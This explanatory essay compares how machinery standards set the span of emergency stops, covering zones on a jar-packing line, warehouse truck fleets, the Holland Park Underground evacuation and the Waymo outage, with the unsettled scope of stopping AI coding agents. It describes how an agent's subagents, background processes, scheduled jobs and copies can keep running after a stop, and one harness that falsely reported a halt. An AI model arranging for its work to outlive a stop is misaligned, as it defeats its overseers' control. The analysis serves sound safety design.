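# How far a stop command reaches: machine zones, fleets and AI agents

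## What a stop command is and what its scope means

A stop command is an order to halt something that is running, such as a saw, an escalator, a group of driverless cars or a computer program. Its scope is the set of things it should halt. Designers of industrial machines decide the scope of each stop button before the machine runs. Designers of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, have not agreed on what a stop should halt, so the same word on a button can mean different things in two products.

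Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The agent starts two subagents, which are further agents that do part of its work. One searches the code for the fault while the other rewrites the automated tests. The agent also launches a trial version of the shop as a background program, to try the repair on. Finally, it schedules a job that will start at two every morning, pick the top bug from the team's list, attempt a fix and submit the result for review. *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of a scheduling feature for its coding agent, gives nearly the same example of a scheduled job. Half an hour in, the programmer sees that the agent has been changing the wrong version of the code, and presses Stop.

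The stop command should certainly halt the agent. It should probably halt the subagents too, since they are working on a repair that nobody wants any more and may be editing the same wrong files. The trial version of the shop is a harder case, because the programmer may have it open in a browser and want to keep it. The nightly job may be the one useful product of the session, or it may repeat the mistake tonight with nobody watching.

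### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only writes text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the program around the model the *harness*. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, sends back the results and repeats until the work is done. A *tool call* is the model's request to run one of the harness's tools, for instance to read a file or execute a command. The call has no effect until the harness acts on it. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives email as an example. A model told to send a message only outputs a request, and whether the message is sent depends on the program that holds the account.

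This division matters for stopping because the harness is ordinary software, so ordinary measures work on it whatever text the model produces. One is to revoke a *credential*, the password, key or token that lets a program use an account or service. If the programmer revokes the credential the nightly job uses to reach the team's code, the job may still start at two in the morning, but it can no longer change the code.

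In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, each *subagent* has its own instructions, tools and permissions and sends its own requests to the model, so it is more than a function inside its parent. Subagents run in the background by default and can start their own subagents, down to a fixed depth. A *background process* is a program that keeps running while the agent does other work. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a command that reaches its time limit normally moves to the background and keeps running, even if no one asked for that.

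A *scheduled job* is a stored instruction to start work later. Between runs there is no process to kill, only an entry in a timetable. Anthropic distinguishes local tasks, which start only while the application is open and the computer is awake, from cloud tasks, which run even when the computer is off. Closing a laptop therefore suspends a local nightly job but does not affect a cloud one.

Finally, a *copy* is another running instance of the same model or agent, possibly on another operator's computers. A colleague of the programmer may be running the same agent on a different task. One person may also run several copies. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen for many background sessions, each a full conversation that continues without a terminal attached. The agent in the checkout case did not start the colleague's copy and may have no link to it, so a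 stop that is passed only to what the agent started will not reach that copy.

### Emergency, ordinary and protective stops

Engineers distinguish several kinds of stop, and the emergency stop has the strictest definition. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines it as a function that is started by a single human action and is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machinery or damage to work in progress. The function must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine, but it may not impair other protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once someone triggers the stop, it holds until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may take effect on the halted operations before the reset, and the reset itself may not restart the machine.

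ISO also asks designers to build the stop function so that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects." A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should not have to work out what else in the hall will stop. The designer therefore decides in advance which section of the machinery each button acts on, called its *span of control*.

An ordinary stop lacks the urgency and priority of an emergency stop. Perez describes both kinds on escalators. Staff use a "glide stop" for routine halts, which slows the steps gradually so that riders keep their balance. The emergency stop takes effect immediately and can injure riders if someone presses the button without need.

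A sensor triggers a protective stop, so no one has to press a button. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of an ABB manual for industrial robots, gives the example of presence-sensing devices wired to the robot controller's protective inputs, so that the arm halts when a person steps into its working area. Chemical plants use the same principle on a larger scale. Sensors measure conditions such as pressure, and when a reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system closes valves in a set order until the plant reaches a safe state. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to such safeguards and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for them.

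By these definitions, the Esc key in Claude Code triggers an ordinary stop. It interrupts the agent's current turn. Anthropic explains that if the person typed more messages while the agent was busy, the program keeps them and sends them right away. This is convenient for someone who wants to redirect the work, but it is the reverse of ISO's rule against start commands, because pressing Esc to stop one task can start another.

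### Stop categories

Stops also differ in how they bring a machine to rest. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts them into three categories by what happens to the power:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop, because nothing steers the machine from then on. A motor-driven axis may coast for some time, and Schneider Electric, in *Definitions*, warns people to stay out of its zone of operation until it has come to rest.
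- **Category 1** uses the power to brake and then removes it. ABB's IRC5 robot controller brings the arm to a halt with its own motors and cuts their power after about one second.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. Universal Robots, in *Stop Categories*, describes a robot arm that stops without leaving its programmed path, with its drives still live.

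A heavy arm that loses power at full speed can do more harm than one that brakes, so category 0 is not always the safest choice. Designers choose between the categories by assessing the risks of the particular machine. According to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 can be used for an emergency shutdown, but category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. The likely reason is that category 2 leaves the drives powered, so the machine can move again.

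The categories apply loosely to software. Killing the harness in the middle of a command resembles category 0, and can leave a file half-written much as cutting a machine's power can leave an axis coasting. Letting the command finish and then closing the session is closer to category 1. Pressing Esc, which leaves the session open for another instruction, looks most like category 2. For both machines and software, the category describes how the stop happens but not how much it stops. A category 0 stop may cut power to one motor or to an entire production line.

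### Coverage, delivery and confirmation

The programmer's key press raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the stop covers, how the order reaches everything it covers, and how anyone knows that it worked. A stop command needs a good answer to all three.

A stop command's coverage can fail even when everything else about it works. Suppose the Stop button halts the agent, both subagents and the trial shop within a second, and the screen correctly reports four things stopped. The nightly job still starts at two in the morning, because the button never covered it. Real products can have several stop controls that cover different things. In the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Esc stops the current response or tool call, while a separate key combination, which the user must press twice within three seconds, kills all background subagents in the session. Coverage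 can also change. A patch by the developer friel-openai (2026), *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, responds to the complaint that interrupting an agent also ended long-running background programs, which surprised people who kept a development server going. With the patch, an interrupt leaves those programs running, and a separate command ends them. Someone used to the old behaviour would now press the same key and leave more running than before.

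A stop can also reach further than intended. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and that the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

Now suppose the button covers all five things, including the nightly job, but one subagent runs on a remote server whose connection has just dropped. The harness sends the order, gets no answer from that server, and tells the programmer that four things have stopped and one has not responded. The coverage and the report are both correct, but the subagent keeps editing files because delivery failed.

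Confirmation is the least visible of the three. Even if everything in the programmer's case has halted, the screen will keep listing a subagent as active if its final notice gets lost. The programmer then hunts for a process that no longer exists, or revokes credentials that the whole team needs. The opposite mistake, reporting success while work continues, is more dangerous. Joshi found it in Crewroom, a harness Joshi had built. Pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end in all three trials. Delivery and confirmation had both failed, and the false report hid the failed delivery. Three trials by the developer, in one mode of one program, don't show how common the fault is elsewhere, but they do establish that a program can acknowledge a stop on screen without halting the process.

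### Why machines have an answer and agents do not

There is a settled method for deciding what a stop command covers on a machine, because the designer can list the machine's parts. A press or a packing line leaves the workshop with a certain number of motors, cylinders and valves, and it will have the same ones ten years later. The designer can go through the list, work out which movements could hurt a person standing at each button, and wire the buttons accordingly. Linked machines make this harder, since halting all of them may create new hazards, but their parts are still fixed. ISO's definition of the span of control relies on this when it refers to a "predetermined section of the machinery."

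An agent adds to its own parts as it runs. Four of the five things in the checkout case did not exist when the programmer typed the request, and no designer could have listed them in advance. Their number can grow quickly. Anthropic notes that a single Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, and the session can also have subagents with subagents of their own.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a paper from the Australian research agency CSIRO on testing AI systems safely, explains that by the time someone stops an agent, it may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a later action or launched a program that continues independently. Instructions it saved may also influence other programs after its own run has ended. Stopping the agent can itself trigger new activity if another program is set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent.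 The paper presents these as design problems and proposes remedies, but does not measure how often they occur. The remedies depend on recording whatever each agent starts while the system is running.

Ownership complicates the matter further. One manufacturer or plant usually controls every motor on a packing line, but in the checkout case the trial shop runs on the programmer's laptop, the model on its developer's servers, and the nightly job perhaps on a cloud company's. Perez observes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none of them can stop all of it. Several of the AI laws and frameworks that Perez surveyed call for a means of halting the system, such as the EU AI Act's "stop button", but leave open where in the system the halt should apply.

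## How machinery decides which hazards a stop covers

A designer who knows every part of a machine must still decide which button stops which parts. The designer could give every motor its own button, or wire every button in a factory to one switch. The machinery standards start from a wide stop and let the designer narrow it for certain reasons.

### The whole machine by default

Under clause 4.1.2 of ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, the span of control of each emergency stop device covers the whole machine by default. All the emergency stop buttons on an ordinary lathe or press therefore do the same thing, and nobody has to choose which one to press.

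The clause allows an exception where a single span would be unsuitable, for example because stopping all linked machinery could create additional hazards or "unnecessarily affect production." The second example lets a designer leave some machinery running for commercial reasons. The designer still cannot leave hazardous machinery running beside the person who pressed the button, because the same standard requires the stop to end hazardous movements without creating new hazards and without further action by anyone.

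A stop that covers the whole machine doesn't necessarily cut power to all of it. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep working after the stop, such as brakes and the magnetic chucks that hold workpieces in place. If a chuck lost power while the workpiece was still spinning, the piece could fly off.

Under the exception, a span can be a section of a machine, an entire machine or a group of machines. ISO requires the designer to consider five factors when drawing the boundaries. Two are which area of the machine people can see and whether they could recognise a hazardous situation by sight, noise or smell. A worker at one end of a sixty-metre line cannot see a colleague's arm caught at the other end, and cannot tell whether stopping the far end would make matters worse. The other three are the safety implications of the production process, the places where people are likely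 to be exposed to hazards, and any hazards next to the span. The process matters in an oven with a belt running through it, for example, because the goods inside may catch fire if the belt stops and the heat stays on.

A designer who uses several spans has duties that don't arise with a single span. The designer must define the spans clearly and make them identifiable, and people must be able to connect each button readily with the hazard it is for. People must also be able to identify each button's span. A summary published with ISO 13850 says they should be able to do this at the button itself, preferably from its location or a pictogram. Spans may overlap; for example, two buttons in different places may both stop the same conveyor.

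### Machines joined into a system

The question gets harder when a factory links machines that different suppliers built. ISO 11161, *Safety of Machinery — Integrated Manufacturing Systems* (2007), covers groups of machines that work together under linked controls and pass material from one to the next. The standard treats such a group as "a whole new and different machine", because joining machines can create dangers that none of their makers foresaw. A new staircase may let people reach over a guard that used to be high enough. A conveyor may block the side where the supplier expected technicians to service a press. Removing a guard so that a robot can feed a machine may leave a gap that a person could reach through.

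The standard makes the *integrator*, the company or person who assembles the group, responsible for its safety. The integrator needs help from suppliers who each know only part of the group, and has to check that each machine's protective measures still work in its new place.

If the group counts as one machine, every stop button would by default stop all of it. People frequently enter such systems to inspect, clean, adjust or clear jams, and stopping the whole system for this work is often impractical. In those cases, ISO requires the integrator to divide the system into zones.

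A *task zone* is a predetermined space in or around the machinery where a person can do a certain job. A *control zone* is a portion of the machinery that the control system coordinates as a unit. Eitzman, a practitioner quoted in the trade magazine Control Design, says people do their work in the task zone, while the control zone concerns devices such as interlocks, presence sensors and emergency stops. The boundaries need not coincide, so someone standing in one small task zone may be within reach of machinery from three control zones.

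### Layout analysis on a small packing line

The procedure for drawing these zones is called *layout analysis*. The US standard ANSI B11.20 describes it most fully, with a thirty-page annex of examples. Christopher Soranno, who chaired the standard's subcommittee, summarises the steps in Control Engineering's *Exploring the updated safety standard for integrated manufacturing systems*. The 2007 edition of ISO 11161 contains much the same steps but doesn't use the term.

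One example is a small packing line for glass jars. A robot sets jars on a conveyor, which carries them across an open aisle to a packaging machine. The machine folds a cardboard sleeve around six jars and seals it with hot jaws. The robot and the packaging machine each have their own fence with a gate. When the conveyor stops, the robot can keep working for a few minutes by filling a buffer tray. Twice an hour, a sleeve jams and an operator goes through the packaging machine's gate to pull it out. ISO illustrates its procedure with a nearly identical group consisting of a robot, a machine tool and a conveyor.

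**System limits.** The integrator first writes down what the line does, how far it extends and where its parts meet. The jar line's parts meet in two places, where the robot puts jars on the belt and where the belt enters the packaging machine. The integrator also has to consider people who don't work on the line. Anyone may walk down the aisle, so the belt needs protection there even though no one works beside it.

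Next, the integrator pairs each task with the hazards a person would face while doing it. Someone clearing a jam faces the closing jaws, their heat and the jars that the belt keeps pushing forward. Someone changing the robot's gripper faces the moving arm, and someone cleaning the belt faces the rollers. ISO also asks the integrator to consider how often and how long people intervene, and which route they take, since the way in may be dangerous even if the spot where they work is safe.

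The integrator then marks on the floor plan where each task happens, which parts must halt for it and which may continue. The plan must also show any part that would stop the rest if it halted. This gives the jar line two task zones, one inside each fence. The line has three control zones, because the conveyor reaches into both fenced areas and must be able to stop with either machine.

Whether the division is worth having depends on that last marking. Without the buffer tray, the robot would have nothing to do once the belt halted, so a separate zone for it would save little time during a jam. One zone with one span would then be simpler and would follow the default.

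**Risk reduction measures.** The integrator removes hazards by design where possible before guarding against them. This might mean replacing the hot jaws with cold glue, or moving an adjusting screw outside the fence so that nobody has to enter to turn it. For the hazards that remain, each gate can have an *interlock*, a switch that prevents the machinery from running while the gate is open. The opening where the belt passes through the fence needs its own protection. A long tunnel could keep arms out. Alternatively, a light curtain could stop the machinery when something breaks its beams, but the control system must suspend the curtain briefly to let each jar through.

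**The span of each device.** The integrator decides what each button stops only at this stage. ISO requires a defined span for emergency stops, gate interlocks, presence sensors, power disconnects and several other devices. The spans can nest, so one emergency stop button may cover everything that two separate gates cover.

The integrator repeats these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable and the line can still do its job. According to Control Engineering, a further round may change the layout, equipment, access, task or operating modes. For example, an operator may need to watch the packaging machine's jaws move to find out why sleeves keep jamming, which is impossible if the machine is stopped. The integrator can add a mode in which the jaws move slowly while the operator holds down an enabling switch and the other movements stay blocked. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard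 for industrial robot systems, includes such a mode, called "process observation." ISO 11161 gives less than 250 millimetres per second as an example of reduced speed for a robot. When the guards are off in this way, an emergency stop must be within easy reach inside the zone.

### Which button stops what

The table shows one reasonable result for the jar line. It follows a pattern in the annex to ISO 11161, where two zones share a conveyor and the devices of either zone stop it.

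| Emergency stop | Robot | Conveyor | Packaging machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons in the robot zone | Stops | Stops | Keeps running |
| Buttons in the packaging zone | Keeps running | Stops | Stops |
| Pull cord along the aisle | Keeps running | Stops | Keeps running |
| Button at the main panel | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Each gate has the same span as the buttons in its zone. Opening the packaging gate halts the packaging machine and the belt, and the robot turns to its buffer tray. All the buttons inside one fence do the same thing, as ISO requires for emergency stops in a task zone, so the operator can press whichever is nearest.

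The conveyor column matters most. Suppose the integrator had left the belt out of the packaging zone's span. A sleeve jams, and the operator presses the button, waits for the jaws to open and reaches in. The packaging machine has stopped, as the button's label indicates, but the belt still delivers a jar every two seconds. The jars can't enter the blocked machine, so they press against each other and the machine's frame, where the operator's fingers are. After a minute, thirty jars have built up, and when the operator pulls the sleeve free, the row lurches forward.

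The danger in this story arises at the *interface*, where material passes from one zone to the next. Neither machine is faulty, and the danger appears only because one side has stopped and the other has not. ISO requires that there be no hazard at the interface between a zone and the rest of the system once someone has used that zone's emergency stop, but the integrator can choose how to achieve this.

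The simplest way is to include the conveyor in the span. Another is to split the belt in two, so that the last metre stops with the packaging zone while the rest keeps moving and the jars collect harmlessly. The integrator could also leave the whole belt running and add a barrier that holds the jars back before they reach the operator. In one of ISO's examples, a conveyor has its own emergency stops, and the buttons and gates of the neighbouring zones do not affect it. Such a design depends entirely on the barrier or tunnel at the opening.

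The annex also has a stop that covers much less than a zone. A light curtain and a pressure mat protect the place where a person loads parts, and stepping in halts only the robot and the loading fixture. Otherwise, the whole zone would stop every time someone stepped in to load parts.

When a zone stops, the machinery that is still running may need a signal that it has stopped. The robot on the jar line, for example, should not put jars on a halted belt. The 1994 edition of ISO 11161, which India republished as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Automation Systems* (2003), required that the rest of the system be notified whenever a zone was in an emergency stop. It also recommended that each clearly distinguishable zone have its own emergency stop for that zone only. The emergency stop clause in the 2007 edition drops the notification rule and allows a button's span to include several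 zones. It still requires a safe interface, and in practice the control system will often have to signal the stop to the running machinery to achieve one.

### Linked machines in law

European law turns these design rules into obligations for manufacturers. The European edition of ISO 13850 lists the legal requirement it supports, which is section 1.2.4.3 of Annex I to the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), on emergency stops. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal and a member state has adopted it, a manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to conform to that requirement.

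The next section of the directive, 1.2.4.4, requires that the stop controls of machines designed to work together, including their emergency stops, can halt both the machine itself and any related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. The annex to the European edition of ISO 13850 does not mention this section. A manufacturer could therefore build an emergency stop that meets the standard for the packaging machine alone and still have to determine whether it must also stop the conveyor.

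ISO 11161 similarly requires the integrator to design the system so that an emergency stop can halt all the equipment upstream and downstream of the machine "if their continued operation can be hazardous." Both rules are conditional, so someone has to work out which connected equipment would be dangerous if it kept running. Neither rule requires every button to stop everything connected to the machine. On the jar line, the belt is dangerous to the operator in the packaging zone, but the robot behind its own fence is not.

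In the US state of Washington, the Administrative Code requires an emergency stop for each conveyor. The stop must control that conveyor directly and must not "require other equipment to be stopped in order to stop the conveyor," so someone caught in the belt does not have to wait for a packaging machine to finish its cycle. A second button may still stop the entire line. The code adds a stricter requirement where an employee could fall onto a conveyor that feeds a hazardous machine, such as a saw or a wood chipper, because the belt could carry them into it.

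### The revision of ISO 11161

In June 2026, the 2007 edition of ISO 11161 was still the published edition, and ISO listed its replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. The revision has been slow. ISO abandoned a 2023 draft and sent a new one out for comment in July 2024.

The 2024 ISO draft formally defines layout analysis as a method for identifying hazards and task zones and for determining control zones and spans of control. It also defines "control zone", which the 2007 definitions did not include, and has a separate clause on identifying these zones. The annex of worked examples of zones and spans grows from four pages to sixteen. The definition of span of control includes a note that an emergency stop button can cause either a local or a global stop.

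The draft also covers more systems. The 2007 definition required the machines to be linked by equipment that moves material between them. The 2024 definition requires only that they be "interconnected by controls and act together in a coordinated manner". Two machines that never exchange a part can therefore form one system if one of them acts on signals from the other. A machine in the system may be mobile. The draft applies again whenever a modification changes an existing system's configuration, function, capability or location. It has a new clause on cyber security.

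The 2024 ISO draft also changes *local control*, in which a person operates part of the system from a nearby panel. The 2007 edition defined it by the zone the panel was in. The draft says the whole span of the local control must be in the person's direct view, without mirrors or cameras. This ties a control's reach to what its user can see, much like the first of the five factors in ISO 13850. The final text may differ from the draft on any of these points.

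### Spans that are too narrow

A stop whose span is too narrow can leave a hazard running, as happened with the conveyor on the jar line. A similar fault can occur within a single machine. In March 2007, OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, cited an employer for not providing an emergency stop at the operator's station that would halt all the hazardous motions of a machine with rotating parts, belts, gears and cutting heads. J. J. Keller, a publisher of workplace safety guidance, reproduces part of the citation. OSHA proposed bringing the machine's existing stop functions into line with an electrical safety standard, which suggests that the machine had a stop but that it covered too little. The citation describes workers' exposure to danger and does not report an injury.

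A narrow span can also confuse the person pressing the button. In *Emergency stop buttons with different functions*, a contributor to an engineering forum describes a control panel that had two emergency stops, one for each of two diesel engines, and needed a third for the control system. The contributor thought it dangerous to put several such buttons side by side, because an operator in a panic cannot know which one to push.

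Under ISO 13850, people should be able to press a stop button without considering the effects, but with three different buttons on one panel they have to consider the effects to choose. The standard also requires that people can readily connect each button with its hazard, which reduces the problem where the buttons are far apart. The operator on the jar line presses the nearest one, and it stops whatever is dangerous there. Where the buttons are close together, the operator can't choose by distance, and labels are of limited help to someone with a second to react. It is therefore safer to base each button's span on the floor plan than on the wiring.

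### Spans that are too wide

Widening a stop to remove one danger can create another, though the example here is one person's account of one panel. One button that cuts everything is the obvious remedy for the forum's panel, but the same contributor pointed out that it would also stop the engine that drives the generator. The machine works mainly at night, so only the emergency lights would stay on, perhaps while colleagues were trying to free someone from the machinery.

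A document from the European Commission describes an emergency stop as halting the hazardous functions of machinery. These do not include lighting or a clamp that holds up a heavy load. A stop wide enough to include them may itself create a hazard.

A wide span also reduces production. Suppose clearing a jam on the jar line takes one minute when only the packaging zone and belt stop, but four minutes when the whole line stops, because the robot has to find its starting position again. With two jams an hour, the wide stop loses six more minutes every hour, a tenth of the working time. According to Control Engineering, the biggest benefit of dividing a system into control zones is that people can work safely in one section while the others keep running.

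Downtime can create a safety problem because people try to avoid it. An operator who loses four minutes at every jam may wedge the gate switch closed and reach in while the line runs. The 2024 ISO draft says that short downtime and a prompt restart are essential "to lessen the motivation to defeat risk reduction measures." The 2007 edition makes the milder claim that good zoning should keep operators from using the machinery in ways its designers did not intend. The reasoning is plausible, but neither document gives figures on how often people bypass a stop or how much zoning reduces this.

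A stop that is too wide annoys everyone from the first day, and the lost minutes appear in the production records, but one that is too narrow may go unnoticed for years, until someone reaches into a machine they believe is safe. That is a good reason to start with the whole machine and make the designer justify each reduction. However, a wide stop becomes a narrow one once an operator wedges the gate switch, because opening the gate no longer stops anything, although the drawings still show it stopping the whole line.

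## How one stop reaches a fleet or a network

The jar line is bolted to one floor, and each of its buttons is wired to the motors it stops. A *fleet*, a set of similar units such as vehicles or servers that one operator runs, is harder to halt. Its units often move and share space with other people's traffic, so the machines near a hazard change from minute to minute. The stop command usually travels by radio or over a computer network, so it may arrive late or get lost. Each vehicle also stops wherever it happens to be, which may be in front of a fire exit or in the path of an ambulance.

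### One truck, one aisle or the whole warehouse

Suppose thirty driverless trucks carry pallets around a warehouse while a central computer plans their routes. Someone who sees a truck about to crush a box needs to stop only that truck. Someone who has to walk into aisle 7 to pick up broken bottles needs every truck in the aisle to stop and the others to stay out. If the central computer starts sending trucks to the wrong places, the supervisor needs to stop all thirty.

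ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers the trucks and the systems they belong to. It requires an emergency stop on each truck and classifies floor zones by how people and trucks share them. In the strictest kind, the confined zone, barriers keep people away from running trucks.

The button on the truck is the most dependable of the three stops because it acts on the truck's own brakes and works even if the network is down. But it stops only that truck, and the person pressing it has to get close to a moving vehicle. Under ISO 13850's default, the button's span of control is the whole truck, and the integrator decides whether it should also stop other trucks. Under the 2024 draft of ISO 11161, the thirty trucks could count as one system, which makes that decision harder to avoid.

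A zone stop is harder to build here than on the jar line, where the packing zone always contains the same machine. Aisle 7 may contain two trucks now and five in a minute. The central computer can send an order to each truck it has recorded in the aisle, but a truck that last reported its position three seconds ago may have driven in since. Alternatively, the computer can send all thirty trucks a notice that aisle 7 is closed, and each truck can check its own position against the closure. Either way, trucks inside and outside the aisle need different orders. A truck that halts across the entrance could trap the person inside.

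The fleet stop is the easiest to define, since it covers everything, but it can have the worst side effects. Some of the thirty trucks may halt in front of exits or under a fire shutter. This matters little if the problem is faulty routing, but during a fire the trucks should clear the exits before they stop. The supervisor therefore needs one command that stops the whole fleet immediately and another that makes the whole fleet clear the exits first.

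### When silence means stop

A button on a wall can send its signal through a wire, but a handheld control for a crane has to use radio or infrared. IEC 62745, a 2017 standard for cableless controls on machinery, covers this link. It calls the operator's control the *remote station* and the receiver on the machine the *base station*, and it distinguishes two ways the link can cause a stop.

In an *active stop*, the remote station transmits a stop signal. A *passive stop* happens when the base station no longer receives a valid signal, for example because the operator has walked out of range, the battery has failed or another device is interfering. The machine can therefore stop even if no stop message gets through. While the operator is giving no command, the remote station can keep sending *neutral frames*, short data packets that start no hazardous movement but show that the link is working.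 If these cease, the machine stops. The standard allows an operator to end transmission by, for example, removing the remote station's battery without a tool, which also causes a passive stop. Software engineers use the same principle in *leases*, which are permissions to run that expire unless renewed.

Not every signal counts as valid. A frame has to carry the address of the machine it is meant for and pass an error check, so that interference or a neighbouring crane's control cannot pass for the operator's command. For safety functions, the IEC standard limits the expected number of undetected errors per hour, which it calculates as

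Λ = R × ν × b

where *R* is the probability that a corrupted frame passes the check, *ν* is the maximum number of safety messages per hour and *b* is the maximum number of base stations listening. The result must be less than one per cent of the rate of dangerous failures that the designer has specified for the function.

The last factor matters for fleets because each machine has its own chance of misreading a frame. If a control sends ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, for a function that is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, and one machine receives them, corruption may go undetected in no more than about one frame in 3.6 trillion. If thirty machines receive them, the limit is thirty times stricter, at about one in 108 trillion.

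The standard also requires that reconnection alone not cause any hazardous movement. When the signal returns, the base station ignores commands for such movement until it has received a neutral frame, and the operator has to act deliberately, for instance by releasing the lever and pushing it again. Otherwise a crane could lurch as soon as its radio recovered because the operator was still pushing the lever.

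These rules apply only to controls that a person operates. The standard excludes wireless links between other parts of a machine, so it does not specify what a warehouse truck should do when it loses its connection to the central computer. A draft second edition, on which voting closed in February 2026, keeps that exclusion. The IEC draft sets out separate cases for one or several remote stations controlling one or several machines, and adds clauses on localisation and cybersecurity, including protection against jamming and the replay of recorded signals.

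### What the rule costs when the network fails

Stopping whenever the signal is lost is safe for a crane with one operator, but it is more awkward for thirty trucks on one wireless network. If the network fails, all thirty lose their signal together, so one faulty radio can stop the fleet without anyone ordering it. Which trucks stop depends on which ones share the failed equipment, regardless of the zones the integrator drew on the floor plan. A person with a jammer can cause the same kind of stop deliberately.

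The designer can make the trucks wait longer after losing the signal before they stop. A longer wait keeps brief dropouts from halting them, but it also lets them run unsupervised for longer. At 1.5 metres per second, a truck travels 75 centimetres before it starts to brake if the wait is half a second, and 15 metres if it is ten seconds.

A truck that loses contact but can detect obstacles by itself can also drive slowly to the nearest marked bay and wait there. This keeps the aisles clear, but it relies on the truck's sensors and software when something has already gone wrong. A crane that is holding a load over people's heads and cannot detect what is below should stop moving. The right response to lost contact therefore depends on what the unit can still do safely by itself, and on whether stopping where it is would be more dangerous than moving a little further.

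### A passenger alarm on the London Underground

Railways faced this choice long before driverless trucks existed. On the London Underground's Central line, pulling a passenger alarm applies the emergency brake only if at least part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency better than in a tunnel. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes an evening when the response to an alarm did not go as intended, even though this rule worked as designed.

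On 25 August 2013, at about 18:35, a busy westbound train was leaving Holland Park when smoke from a faulty motor entered the carriages. A passenger pulled an alarm. The train had moved about five metres, so the brake came on and stopped it with the front carriage partly in the tunnel, the rest beside the platform and all the doors locked. Passengers pulled six more alarms over almost three minutes.

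The driver opened the intercom to one carriage and asked what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. About 47 seconds after the train stopped, he called the line controller, who manages the trains along the line, and reported an unknown problem in the fifth carriage. The controller said he would ask station staff to help, but RAIB has no record that he did. The driver then removed his keys, which shut down the cab, and walked back through the train to investigate.

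Staff at the previous station had already reported a burning smell. The report reached a second line controller, who was about to take over the shift and did not at first connect it with the alarm. A colleague phoned Holland Park to have someone check the train, but investigators found no sign that anyone acted on the call, and nobody told the driver about the smell.

The driver did not open the doors because the Underground's rules required him to investigate first. Passengers who got out in the tunnel could have fallen between the train and the wall or touched the electrified rail. But the people inside took the locked doors and the silence as signs that nobody was coming. Some could hear the station's automatic announcements telling everyone to leave. After about 100 seconds, passengers began climbing out through the gaps between carriages, and around thirteen people, including children,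 left that way. A member of staff opened one set of doors about three minutes after the stop, and the driver opened the rest at the platform a minute later. RAIB received no reports of injuries.

The stop also affected trains whose passengers had pulled no alarm. One stalled in the tunnel behind, and the westbound service stopped for 19 minutes. The station manager asked the controller to let eastbound trains run through Holland Park without stopping. Keeping them moving was right, because halting them in the tunnels would have trapped more people there, and stopping them at the platform would have let passengers out into a smoky station.

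Perez uses the railway as his model of the *networked stop*, his term for a stop where halting one train affects others and someone has to coordinate those effects in time and across the system. He also points out that no rule can shorten a train's braking distance. Rules can only set speeds, braking standards and the gaps between trains so that the available braking is enough. The train behind must already have enough room to stop when someone pulls an alarm.

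The Central line also has a loss-of-signal rule. Its signalling system sends each train the permitted speed as an electrical code through the track, and a train that cannot detect a code applies its emergency brakes. This protects against collisions, but like the warehouse rule, it applies regardless of where the train will stop.

At Holland Park, the brake order arrived within seconds, but the driver never got a clear reason for it. RAIB recommended improving the design of the cab's alarm equipment and having drivers carry a radio when they leave the cab. London Underground reviewed the alarm design and proposed no further action, and RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists that recommendation as implemented. Ten years after Holland Park, passengers escaped from another train that had stopped partly in a station. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham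 Common* (2024) identifies London Underground's failure to fully apply and retain what it learned at Holland Park as a possible factor.

### Robotaxis that wait for an answer

A robotaxi has no platform to stop at and shares the road with everyone else. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car first requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could proceed, and waited for a reply.

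This works as long as few cars ask at once. In its response to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Over the eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis that evening. That cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, so the city probably counted stops as vehicles.

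The effect on emergency services is clearer. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, officials said the company had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo explained that the surge in requests that caused the standstill had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the hearing also included video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

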